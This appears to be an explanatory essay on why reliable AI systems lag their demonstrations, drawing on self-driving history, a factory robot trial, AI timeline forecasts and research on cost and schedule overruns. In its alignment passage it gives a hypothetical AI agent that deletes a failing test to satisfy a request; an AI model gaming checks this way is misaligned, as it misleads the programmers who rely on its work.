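# Why dependable AI systems arrive later than their demonstrations suggest

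## What separates a demonstration from a dependable system, and what counts as late?

AI systems have often managed a task in a demonstration years before anyone could rely on them to do it unattended, and forecasts have often put that reliability too early. Large construction and software projects also have a reputation for finishing late. Whether these delays are really alike matters to anyone who plans around a date for AI, including researchers who hope to make advanced systems safe before they are widely used.

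A robot trial in car factories is a small example of the gap between a demonstration and a dependable system. In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In the trial, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot ran this model alongside a second one that kept track of the workflow. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), gives the success rate as 96%, but adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot working alone on a night shift that needs 1,000 brackets would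 leave about 40 failed attempts with nobody there to correct them.

The trial was a demonstration. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, on cases its makers chose or prepared for. A dependable system succeeds often enough, and its failures are mild and predictable enough, that people can use it without checking each result.

How badly a system fails matters as much to its dependability as how often it fails. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "demo-to-product gap" in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Around 2014, a friend took him through Palo Alto in an early car from what is now Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. He now thinks the gap is widest where failures do the most harm. He includes a good deal of software in that, because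 a bug in a system that holds millions of Social Security numbers can expose all of them, whereas a bug in a weekend project is only a nuisance. The success rate that makes a system dependable therefore varies with the job.

### From first success to use at scale

Between the first showing and everyday reliance a system usually passes through several stages. Driving has been through most of them.

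1. First success: the system does the task at least once. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich.
2. Benchmark score: the system attempts a fixed set of cases under fixed rules, which yields a success rate. Driving's nearest equivalent was the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. DeepMind's laboratory tests of its robot model on more than 200 tasks, from tying bows to pipetting liquids, also belong here.
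3. Supervised release: customers use the system while a person watches and can step in. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, it kept an employee in the front passenger seat.
4. Unattended release in a limited setting: nobody checks each result, but the operator restricts where and when the system works. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in parts of several American cities with nobody at the wheel. By Brooks's count, Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.
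5. Unattended release at scale: most of the restrictions go, and people arrange their lives around the system. Karpathy puts the finish line for self-driving here, at the point where people no longer need a driver's licence.

Products do not always move through these stages in order. A chatbot can have millions of users and still be in supervised release if every user reads its answers before acting on them.

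It is also hard to tell from outside whether a system is supervised or unattended, because the supervisor may work remotely. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm this before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars added to the congestion. This account comes from Waymo's own statement, which *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes at length. These remote workers are a human backstop, meaning people who review or can correct a system's output before it does harm. A car that requests help only when it is unsure arguably still meets the definition of dependable, since no one checks each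 of its decisions. But its dependability rests partly on the remote staff, and the companies do not publish how often their cars send these requests.

Whether "AI can do X" is true therefore depends on which stage is meant. "Cars can drive themselves" was true in 1987 of one car on one freeway. It is true today of a taxi fleet in San Francisco, but still false by Karpathy's standard. Someone who predicted in 2010 that cars would drive themselves by 2020 was right if they meant the first stage and wrong if they meant the last.

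Poor reliability is only one of the things that can delay the last stage. Factories also have to build the cars, insurers have to cover them, and the service has to make money. Brooks thinks that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically needs 20 years or more to spread. His main evidence is one example of his own choosing, the operating system Unix, which was begun in 1969 and whose free descendant Linux won Microsoft's acceptance only in 2012. Karpathy, who shares much of Brooks's caution, conceded in the same interview that software adapts far faster than anything physical, and pointed to coding agents that had not existed a year earlier. Either way, slow adoption is weak evidence of poor reliability unless the other causes have been ruled out.

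### How to measure lateness

Suppose a firm estimated 12 months for each of five similar projects, and they took 12, 13, 15, 18 and 62 months. An overrun is the amount by which actual time or cost exceeds the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate, so these overruns are 0%, 8%, 25%, 50% and 417%. The median, or middle value, is 25%, and the mean is 100%. The firm could accurately say either that its typical project runs a quarter over the estimate or that its projects take twice as long as planned on average.

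The 62-month project causes the difference. Without it, the mean overrun drops from 100% to about 21%, while the median moves only from 25% to 17%. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values like this one are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody is five times as tall as average, but some projects do take five times their estimate.

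Now the firm plans a sixth project. The manager lists the tasks, estimates each one and arrives at 12 months again. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the project itself. Her colleague ignores the task list and looks at how the last five projects went. This is the outside view, and those five projects are his reference class. For an even chance of finishing on time, he would plan for 15 months. The extra 25% is an uplift, a correction based on past results. Most people use the inside view for their own work and expect to finish sooner than similar tasks have, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. But if the sixth project is ten times the size of the others, or uses untried tools, the first five may be a poor guide, and the colleague can't tell that from his calculation.

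Reliability is usually measured in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The Mercedes-Benz robot's 96% is about 1.4 nines. Karpathy's rule of thumb is that every nine takes the same amount of work, so a team whose demonstration works 90% of the time has done only the work for the first nine. This is a practitioner's loose impression, and he could not say whether his team at Tesla had got through two nines or three in five years.

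Success rates also depend on how long a task is. Researchers measure this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a human expert would take. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, perhaps much shorter, and that figure matters more to someone who wants to leave the system to work unsupervised.

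Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A programmer who asks an AI agent to make a failing test pass wants it to fix the program. An agent that deletes the test has satisfied the wording of the request without doing what the programmer intended, however skilled it is. Dated targets for AI therefore come in two kinds. A capability milestone concerns what AI can do, such as writing a working compiler by a given year. A safety milestone concerns making AI understood, aligned or safeguarded, such as having a method by a given year for detecting when a model is deceiving its users.

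### What makes a forecast gradable

The forecast "AI will soon transform medicine" is too vague to turn out wrong. A more precise forecast is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 some hospital will let an AI system read mammograms with no radiologist checking the results." It gives a date, a probability, and a result that an outsider could check. One outcome will not show whether 70% was right, but if the same person makes a hundred forecasts at 70% and only 45 come true, that person is overconfident.

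Measuring an overrun also requires knowing when the forecaster made the prediction. If someone in 2018 expects a milestone in 2021 and it arrives in 2024, the three-year estimate took six years, an overrun of 100%. If someone had predicted 2021 in 2008, the same three-year delay would be added to a thirteen-year estimate, an overrun of only 23%. When a milestone has not yet arrived, we know only the minimum overrun. A three-year forecast that is now six years old has overrun by at least 100%. Leaving such cases out would make forecasters look more accurate than they are.

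Brooks has made his predictions easier to check than most forecasters have. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He gave different dates for different kinds of self-driving taxi service. He predicted that a service with fixed pick-up points would come to one major American city no earlier than 2021 and to 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. A service that collects and delivers passengers anywhere within a city area would come no earlier than 2032.

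Even so, one of Brooks's predictions is hard to grade. By January 2025 Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. Brooks declined to mark himself wrong because remote staff help the cars. That is defensible, because the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But his prediction does not make clear whether a car with remote helpers counts as driverless, so a less sympathetic grader could say he was seven years too pessimistic.

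Another limit of Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions is that only an early arrival can refute them. He seems to forget this at times. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. When the share was 8.9% in late 2024, he wrote that he had been far too optimistic, although that share was consistent with the prediction as he had worded it. He was judging a lower bound as if it were his best guess. Measuring overruns requires forecasts that give a latest date, such as "by 2031", or a median date.

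### Most likely, median and target dates

Forecasters also publish best guesses of different kinds. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the median date, by which the milestone has an even chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. The median is later because there is a limit to how early the milestone can arrive, while delays can last for decades. The mean date would be later still, and it does not exist if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. Even if these probabilities are right, the milestone will arrive after 2027 four times out of five. Milestones will therefore tend to arrive after their most likely dates even when the forecasters have made no mistake.

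*AI 2027* shows how easily a forecast's median date can be confused with its most likely date. The scenario, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained that this timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved later, but the team kept 2027 because they still thought it was one of the most likely years, so the date was now near the mode of the forecast rather than the median.

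Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the reporters compared the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match human experts across the board, was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about two and a half years later if 2028 is taken to mean the middle of that year. Measuring from the middle of 2027, the old most likely year, would give three and a half years and overstate the slip by about 40%.

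A target date states what somebody is trying to do. Waymo promised to open in five more American cities in 2026, and it could keep that promise by opening in a few neighbourhoods of each. A company can also miss a target without having misjudged the odds, if the target was ambitious from the start. Companies seldom make clear whether a date they announce is a target or a forecast, and Karpathy suspects that fundraising and the pursuit of attention explain many of the most aggressive dates.

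It is still unclear whether AI, once graders allow for all this, overruns as other large projects do, and whether capability and safety work overrun equally. The second question has larger consequences. If every date slips in the same proportion, events still happen in roughly the planned order, but if capability arrives on time and safety work runs late, developers will have very powerful systems before they know how to align them.

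## How far do large projects and software overrun?

Much of the best-known evidence on overruns comes from one research group, founded by Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who has worked at Oxford and Copenhagen. In the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which Friedemann quotes at length in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, Flyvbjerg recalls asking in the 1990s how often large projects deliver what their planners promise, and finding that nobody knew. His team spent five years collecting estimates and final costs for its first 258 projects, all in transport. The database has since grown many times over, and the group has published results from it at several sizes. Its papers therefore share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

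### Bridges, dams and reactors

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports average inflation-adjusted cost overruns on transport projects of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. About nine projects in ten cost more than estimated, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) found similar averages in a larger set of 2,062 public investments, with 40% for rail, 24% for roads, and 36% each for buildings, tunnels and power plants. Dams had the largest average overrun, given as 96% in the paper's table and 85% in its text.

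Overruns vary much more outside transport. The 2023 book covers more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Nuclear storage projects overran by 238% on average, Olympic Games by 157% and nuclear power plants by 120%, while solar power overran by 1%. The overall average was 62%, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. That average isn't much use to a planner because it depends on the mix of project types in the database.

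A separate team at Boston University compiled its own data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, according to a University of Chicago summary (2025). Nuclear plants overran by 102.5%, reasonably close to Flyvbjerg's 120%, which is some evidence that his figures don't just reflect how his group collects data.

The group also counts how many projects meet their targets. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives the latest figures, from an interview with Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier. Half of all projects finish on budget or better, 8% finish both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner gave almost the same figures for the smaller 2023 database, in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from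 Dan Gardner* (2023). If these are right, about five in six of the projects that stay within budget are late. But the counts are pass-or-fail, so a bridge that opens a week late is presumably counted the same as one that opens ten years late.

Half of all projects keep to budget, but nine in ten transport projects do not. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) also put the share of megaprojects on budget at roughly one in ten. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the database now contains many information technology (IT) projects. According to Percival's newsletter summary of a 2025 analysis by the group, IT projects made up 5,360 of the 11,011 projects, and only 41% of them went over budget.

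### The typical software project

The largest software study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from American federal agencies and half from firms. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the median overrun was zero, but the mean was 80%. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

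These results probably understate how far IT projects overrun. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share records, and firms that keep good records and are willing to show them are likely to be better run than most. The sample also leaves out abandoned projects, which seldom have a final cost.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. It describes the typical project as having no cost overrun and taking 24% longer than planned, but both figures are medians for "normal" projects, those that finished between 30% under budget and 25% over, which were only 31% of the sample. Another 18% overran their budgets by more than 25%, and half of those overran by at least 130%. The remaining 51% were what the paper calls starved projects, whose budgets had been reduced by an average of 75%, which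 is different from finishing under budget. Each extra year of a project's duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun.

Even so, 24% is a believable figure for the typical delay, because older and smaller studies found similar delays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list surveys of 32, 72 and 89 software projects with average delays of 22%, 22% and 23%. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, who interviewed the managers of 42 projects for a 2005 paper, found a smaller median delay of 6%. They also found that teams that planned everything in advance and worked through it in sequence used an average of 29% more hours of work than they had estimated, compared with 9% for teams that worked more flexibly.

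The exception is Little's 2006 study of 106 software projects. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700%. All of them came from one company, so its estimating habits may explain much of the difference.

### Disputes over the data

For years the most quoted figures on software failure came from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, a research firm that sorts projects into successful, challenged and failed. Budzier and Flyvbjerg write that Standish found virtually no success among projects above $6 million, but they reject the idea of a software crisis. Academics who surveyed firms or studied their project portfolios could not find one, and many questioned Standish's data collection methods, which it did not properly explain. Eveleens and Verhoef argued in 2010 that Standish's categories harm organisations that adopt them. Judging managers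 by whether they stay within an estimate could, for example, lead them to pad it.

The main dispute about construction overruns is which estimate to measure them from. Suppose planners first estimate that a railway will cost $100 million, put $130 million in the final business case, sign contracts worth $150 million and end up spending $180 million. The overrun is 80%, 38% or 20%, depending on which of the earlier figures is the baseline. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the formal decision to build. In 2018 two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, objected that this inflates overruns and recommended using the budget at contract instead.

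Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor. But they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had known what it would cost, which requires an estimate that was available when they approved it. This seems right. It also matters for forecasting, because a date given before there is a detailed plan will probably slip by more than the overruns in these datasets.

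Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the findings of Flyvbjerg's group "fake news" and its claim that nine in ten projects go over budget a myth, partly because the original 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had conceded that in 2002, but they think the bias hides overruns, because managers of projects that went badly have good reason to withhold their figures. They add that the exact share over budget was 86%, and that Love himself had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even though he measured from the later contract budget.

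Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34% of the 542 projects in the main dataset overran. But the institute's researchers had deleted 56 projects with very large overruns, and they assumed there had been no early overrun wherever they lacked early cost data. In a smaller set of 51 projects, for which they gathered the data themselves, 65% overran and the average overrun was 52%.

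Flyvbjerg's group has the stronger case on the numbers, but one of its statistical arguments is poor. The group contends that any sample size is adequate once a result is statistically significant. Significance makes it implausible that projects like those in the sample have no average overrun, but it cannot show that other projects around the world are like them. Outsiders can't easily check whether they are, because many sources release their data only under non-disclosure agreements.

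Flyvbjerg and Bester also point out that sponsors mostly go ahead with projects that look cheap. Even if estimators were honest and erred equally in both directions, the projects that went ahead would tend to have estimates that were too low.

### How a power law works

A few enormous overruns pull the mean overrun for IT projects far above the median. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these overruns follow a power law, which describes how quickly cases become rarer as they get larger.

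Let x be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, so that x is 1 for a project on budget and 3 for a 200% overrun. Above a threshold x₀, where the tail begins, a power law has the probability density

f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the tail thins, and a lower α means a fatter tail. For IT costs the researchers estimated x₀ at 2.0 and α at 2.3. Adding up the density from x upwards gives the chance that a project which has already passed the threshold will also pass x:

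P(X > x, given X > 2) = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

The exponent is 1.3, one less than α. Each time x doubles, the chance of exceeding it is multiplied by 2^(−1.3), or about 0.41. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, 41% therefore cost more than four times, 16% more than eight times and 7% more than sixteen times. Under a bell curve, each doubling would shrink the chance by a larger factor than the last, so extreme cases would almost never occur.

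Applying this to a new project also requires knowing how likely it is to reach the tail, where costs more than double. Of the 4,677 IT projects in the data, 495 did so, or 10.6%. The 2022 paper gave 26.5%. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this figure is the share of the 1,870 projects that overran. Applying it to all projects would overstate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

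The chance of a cost overrun above 200% is then 10.6% × (3/2)^(−1.3) = 6.2%, or 1 in 16. A manager who assumes a bell curve might use the average of 25.3% and standard deviation of 50.7% from an earlier study of 155 projects at an Indian software vendor. An overrun of 200% is 3.4 standard deviations above that average, so she would put the chance of exceeding it at about 1 in 3,500.

| Cost overrun of more than | Chance under the bell curve | Chance under the power law |
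|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 14 | 1 in 9 |
| 200% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 16 |
| 300% | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 23 |

The two curves nearly match at a doubling of cost, so a manager who checked her curve only against ordinary overruns would have little reason to doubt it.

### When the average stops being useful

The tail has a finite average only if the exponent is above 1, as it is here at 1.3. The projects can be sorted into bands that cost 2 to 4 times their estimates, 4 to 8 times, 8 to 16 times and so on. If the exponent were exactly 1, each band would hold half as many projects as the band below it, but their overruns would be about twice as large. Each band would then add about the same amount to the average, and because the bands never end, the average would be infinite. With an exponent below 1, each band would add more than the one before.

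At an exponent of 1.3, each band adds about 19% less than the one before, so the total approaches a finite limit. Projects in the tail then cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. They make up a tenth of all IT projects but account for about half of the overall mean of 1.8 times the estimate.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a later paper by Flyvbjerg and four co-authors, compares 23 types of project and finds that only IT has an exponent of 1 or less, which means the average is not finite. Percival gives the value as 0.92. Under this paper's definition of the exponent, the comparable figure from 2022 is 1.3, not 2.3. Two analyses of about the same number of IT projects, by overlapping teams, therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the average is finite.

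The 2022 data do not establish whether the average overrun is finite. The average becomes infinite at an α of 2, which is less than two standard deviations from the researchers' estimate of α (resampling the data gave a standard deviation of 0.20). The result also depends on where the tail is taken to begin, and α fell below 2 for any threshold between about 7 and 19 times a project's original estimate.

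The average overrun from past projects may not hold, because one new disaster can raise it a lot. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean cost overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects. Eleven years later, the mean for about three times as many projects was 80%. The two samples may differ in other ways, but a fat tail of extreme overruns would produce this kind of jump, because a larger sample is more likely to include a catastrophe.

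The tail's exact shape is less certain. Little believed his 106 delays followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the overrun follows a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested both a lognormal and a power law on their cost data and rejected only the lognormal, which is good evidence for a power law but not proof. Even a lognormal can have a far fatter tail than a bell curve, so a manager who relied on a bell curve would be badly wrong in either case.

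### How one fault could spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. If a payroll program starts to store dates differently, every program that reads those dates may have to change. Most faults stay local, but occasionally one hits a component that much of the system relies on. The researchers compare this to lightning in a forest, where the damage depends mainly on how many trees stand close to the one that burns first.

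They simulated 5,000 projects to see whether this could produce a power law. Each project had 300 components costing one unit each, so the planned total was 300 units. About half of the components had no others depending on them, 150 had between one and five dependents, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component incurred an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount equally likely. Its dependents then incurred the same extra cost, as did their dependents, and so on.

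Suppose the extra cost is 60 units. In a component with no dependents, it raises the total from 300 to 360, a 20% overrun. In the component with 75 dependents, it adds at least 4,560 units, so the project costs more than 16 times its estimate.

The simulated overruns fitted a power law with an α of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects, even though the original faults had no fat tail. The explanation is plausible, and it fits another of the study's findings, that small, medium and large projects have similar tails. But the researchers did not test it on real projects, and the simulated result depends heavily on their own choices. They added the two highly connected components by hand and let every fault spread at full strength. The simulated power law also begins at about 29 times the estimate, while the real one begins at 2 times. And since every simulated project contains a fault, the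 model cannot explain why most real IT projects stay within budget.

### Delays have a thinner tail than costs

For timetables, the relevant figures are those for time, which are less alarming. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 of their projects, and these also fitted a power law, with an α of 3.3 and a tail that begins at 8% over the planned time. At that exponent the average is finite. On the fitted curves, about one in eight of the projects that reach twice their estimated cost go on to reach ten times the estimate, but only about one in 40 of those that reach twice their planned time go on to reach ten times the plan.

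Among projects that run more than 8% late, the curve implies that half take at least 46% longer than planned, about a quarter take more than twice as long, and nearly one in ten more than three times as long. A software project planned for a year will typically need about 15 months, but it could plausibly take three years.

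## Why are the estimates too low?

When estimates for large projects are wrong, they are usually too low, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the way people picture their own work, and others blame promoters who understate costs to win approval. A third explanation is purely statistical and would apply even if estimators were neither optimistic nor dishonest. The right way to correct a forecast depends on the cause, because a date set early to please investors needs different treatment from one that its author believes.

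### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described the planning fallacy in 1979, traced it to the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the project at hand rather than from the record of similar projects. People who plan this way usually assume that little will go wrong. But if a job has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going to plan, all ten will go to plan only about 35% of the time.

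Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, an overrun of 64%. Fewer than a third met their predicted date. They also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished even by then. The averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

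The researchers also tested whether the students were optimistic only because they wanted to look efficient. They asked another group about everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and told some of them that the study was about the accuracy of predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the group felt 74% certain that they would finish academic tasks by their predicted dates, but they finished 37% of them by then.

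In another experiment, recalling past experience did little to correct students' predictions. The students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who received no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The optimistic bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe a plausible way in which they might finish this assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions still missed by about as many days as everyone else's, because some were now too late instead of too early.

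These experiments show that people underestimate even when they have no funding to win. They are weaker evidence of how large the bias is in professional projects, because when an hour's work takes a week, most of the delay comes from putting off the start, and people don't put off building a railway tunnel until just before it is due. The thesis is a closer comparison, but that evidence comes from one small sample of students.

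### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately distorting information to get a result, such as approval for a railway. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) quotes a senior consultant recalling one explanation he heard for persistently low estimates: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

American cities, for example, compete for a limited federal budget for public transport, so a city that submits an honest forecast may lose to one that doesn't. In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on such bids. One planner told him that he had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than predicted, the politician blamed his staff's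 forecasts.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) argued more generally, from its 258 transport projects, that deception explains low estimates. It reasoned that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost. Optimistic forecasters would learn from experience, yet underestimates were about as large as they had been 70 years earlier. The paper concluded that promoters had instead learned that low estimates get projects built.

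The argument from learning is weak. The students in the computer experiment recalled their own habits and then ignored them, and a profession might do the same. The researchers also had decision dates for only 111 of the projects, and failing to find a trend in those doesn't show that there was none. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have since softened their position. Their 2018 reply to critics describes delusion and deception as complementary, although *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* still predicts that deception will dominate in the biggest projects, where political pressure is greatest.

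The interviews are better evidence, since planners have little reason to confess to something they did not do. But there were few interviews, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

It can be hard to tell deception from optimism, even with the documents available. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus gave 10% of construction costs as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The estimate described a project in which almost everything went well. Many small investors probably took it for the average outcome, and the directors may have too.

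### How selection turns honest estimates into overruns

Flyvbjerg's other argument, that honest errors would cancel out, overlooks the preference for projects that look cheap, which he and Bester later pointed out. Eliasson and Fosgerau had already shown in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) how much this preference could matter, because we learn the true costs only of projects that are built.

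Suppose a government is considering ten roads, each of which would cost $100 million. Its engineers estimate the costs, in millions of dollars, at 70, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100, 110, 110, 120 and 130. The average estimate is right, but the government then builds the roads with the lowest estimates.

| Roads built | Total estimate ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
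| The cheapest-looking four | 330 | 400 | 21% |
| The cheapest-looking two | 150 | 200 | 33% |

If the government builds four of the ten projects, all four go over budget, even though nobody lied and the engineers were unbiased. The estimates for the other six were 12% too high, but nobody will find out because those projects won't be built. Tougher competition makes the problem worse, so a government that responds to overruns by approving only the most attractive proposals will see larger overruns.

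Real roads differ in cost, which weakens the effect because some are selected for actually being cheap. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore ran simulations on 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to produce estimates, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average. At 50%, they overran by around 30%. When the errors were 40% and only one proposal in ten was selected, the overrun was almost 40%, which matches the average for real railways. Average overruns above 100%, like those of nuclear plants, would require much noisier estimates or much stronger competition.

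The simulations show that selection could produce typical overruns, but they don't establish that it did, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on the true costs of rejected projects. They also accept that there is substantial evidence of deception.

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their guesses of a jar's value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winner can therefore be too optimistic even when the group is too pessimistic on average.

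A client who gives a software contract to the lowest bidder risks choosing a bid that is low because it underestimates the work. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) had professionals estimate programming tasks and then complete them. He found that this selection effect could explain much of the effort overrun. His evidence from real projects also suggested this, but had other possible explanations. Few of the software providers he studied were aware of the effect.

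### Scope growth and Brooks's law

An estimate that was right for the original plan can also become too low if the project grows. For example, a town may agree to a new road only if it includes an extra exit.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracks the projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between entering a plan and being ready for construction, although for half of the projects the increase was 20% or less. After the go-ahead, costs rose much less. Among 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead.

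Part of the early rise is unavoidable, since at first nobody has tested the soil or settled the design. But Eliasson also attributes the rise to how rarely Sweden cancels a project once it is in the plan. Managers then have little reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities can demand extras in return for their cooperation. Nobody knows how much of the rise comes from these extras, because project records list them but seldom give their cost.

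Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not accept scope growth as a root cause. They argue that planners know projects tend to grow, so an estimate that makes no allowance for growth is biased. That seems fair where the growth was predictable, but less fair where a government chose to buy something bigger.

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It comes from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by the computer scientist Fred Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks), who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s.

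Suppose five programmers have three months of work left, or 15 person-months, and their manager hires five more. For two months the newcomers are still learning the system and contribute nothing, and training them takes up half of the original team's time. The team completes five person-months of work instead of ten. All ten programmers then need another month to complete the remaining ten person-months, so they finish after three months, when the original five would have finished alone. A team of ten also has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, compared with 10 pairs in a team of five. Any time they spend coordinating makes the project later than if the manager had hired nobody.

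Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification. The new staff would have helped if they had been trained faster or if more work had remained. The law doesn't explain why the original estimate was too low, but a manager who expects to fix any delay by hiring will probably leave too little slack in the plan.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation, if it were the whole story, would leave different traces.

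| Sole cause | Planners' private forecasts | Estimates across all proposals, built or not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | As optimistic as the published ones | Too low |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Accurate | Too low |
| Selection | Same as the published ones | Right on average |
| Scope growth | Right for the original design | Right for the original designs |

Private forecasts written down before approval would be the best test for deception. One planner interviewed by Flyvbjerg's group said that planners often know the real costs, but that politicians and private backers do not want to hear them because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. This supports the view that costs were misrepresented in some projects, but an interview is weaker evidence than such a forecast because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they knew all along.

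To test selection cleanly, a government would have to build some proposals chosen at random. The thesis study comes close to this, because nobody chose which theses went ahead based on their predicted dates, and the students still overran by 64%. Selection is therefore not the only reason people predict early dates.

Sweden provides some evidence that large overruns can happen without dishonest estimators. Its Transport Administration prepares the estimates, and Eliasson sees no reason for it to understate them, because its budget does not depend on the estimate for any one project. But Eliasson works there, and he accepts that outside promoters have every reason to make their favourite projects look cheap.

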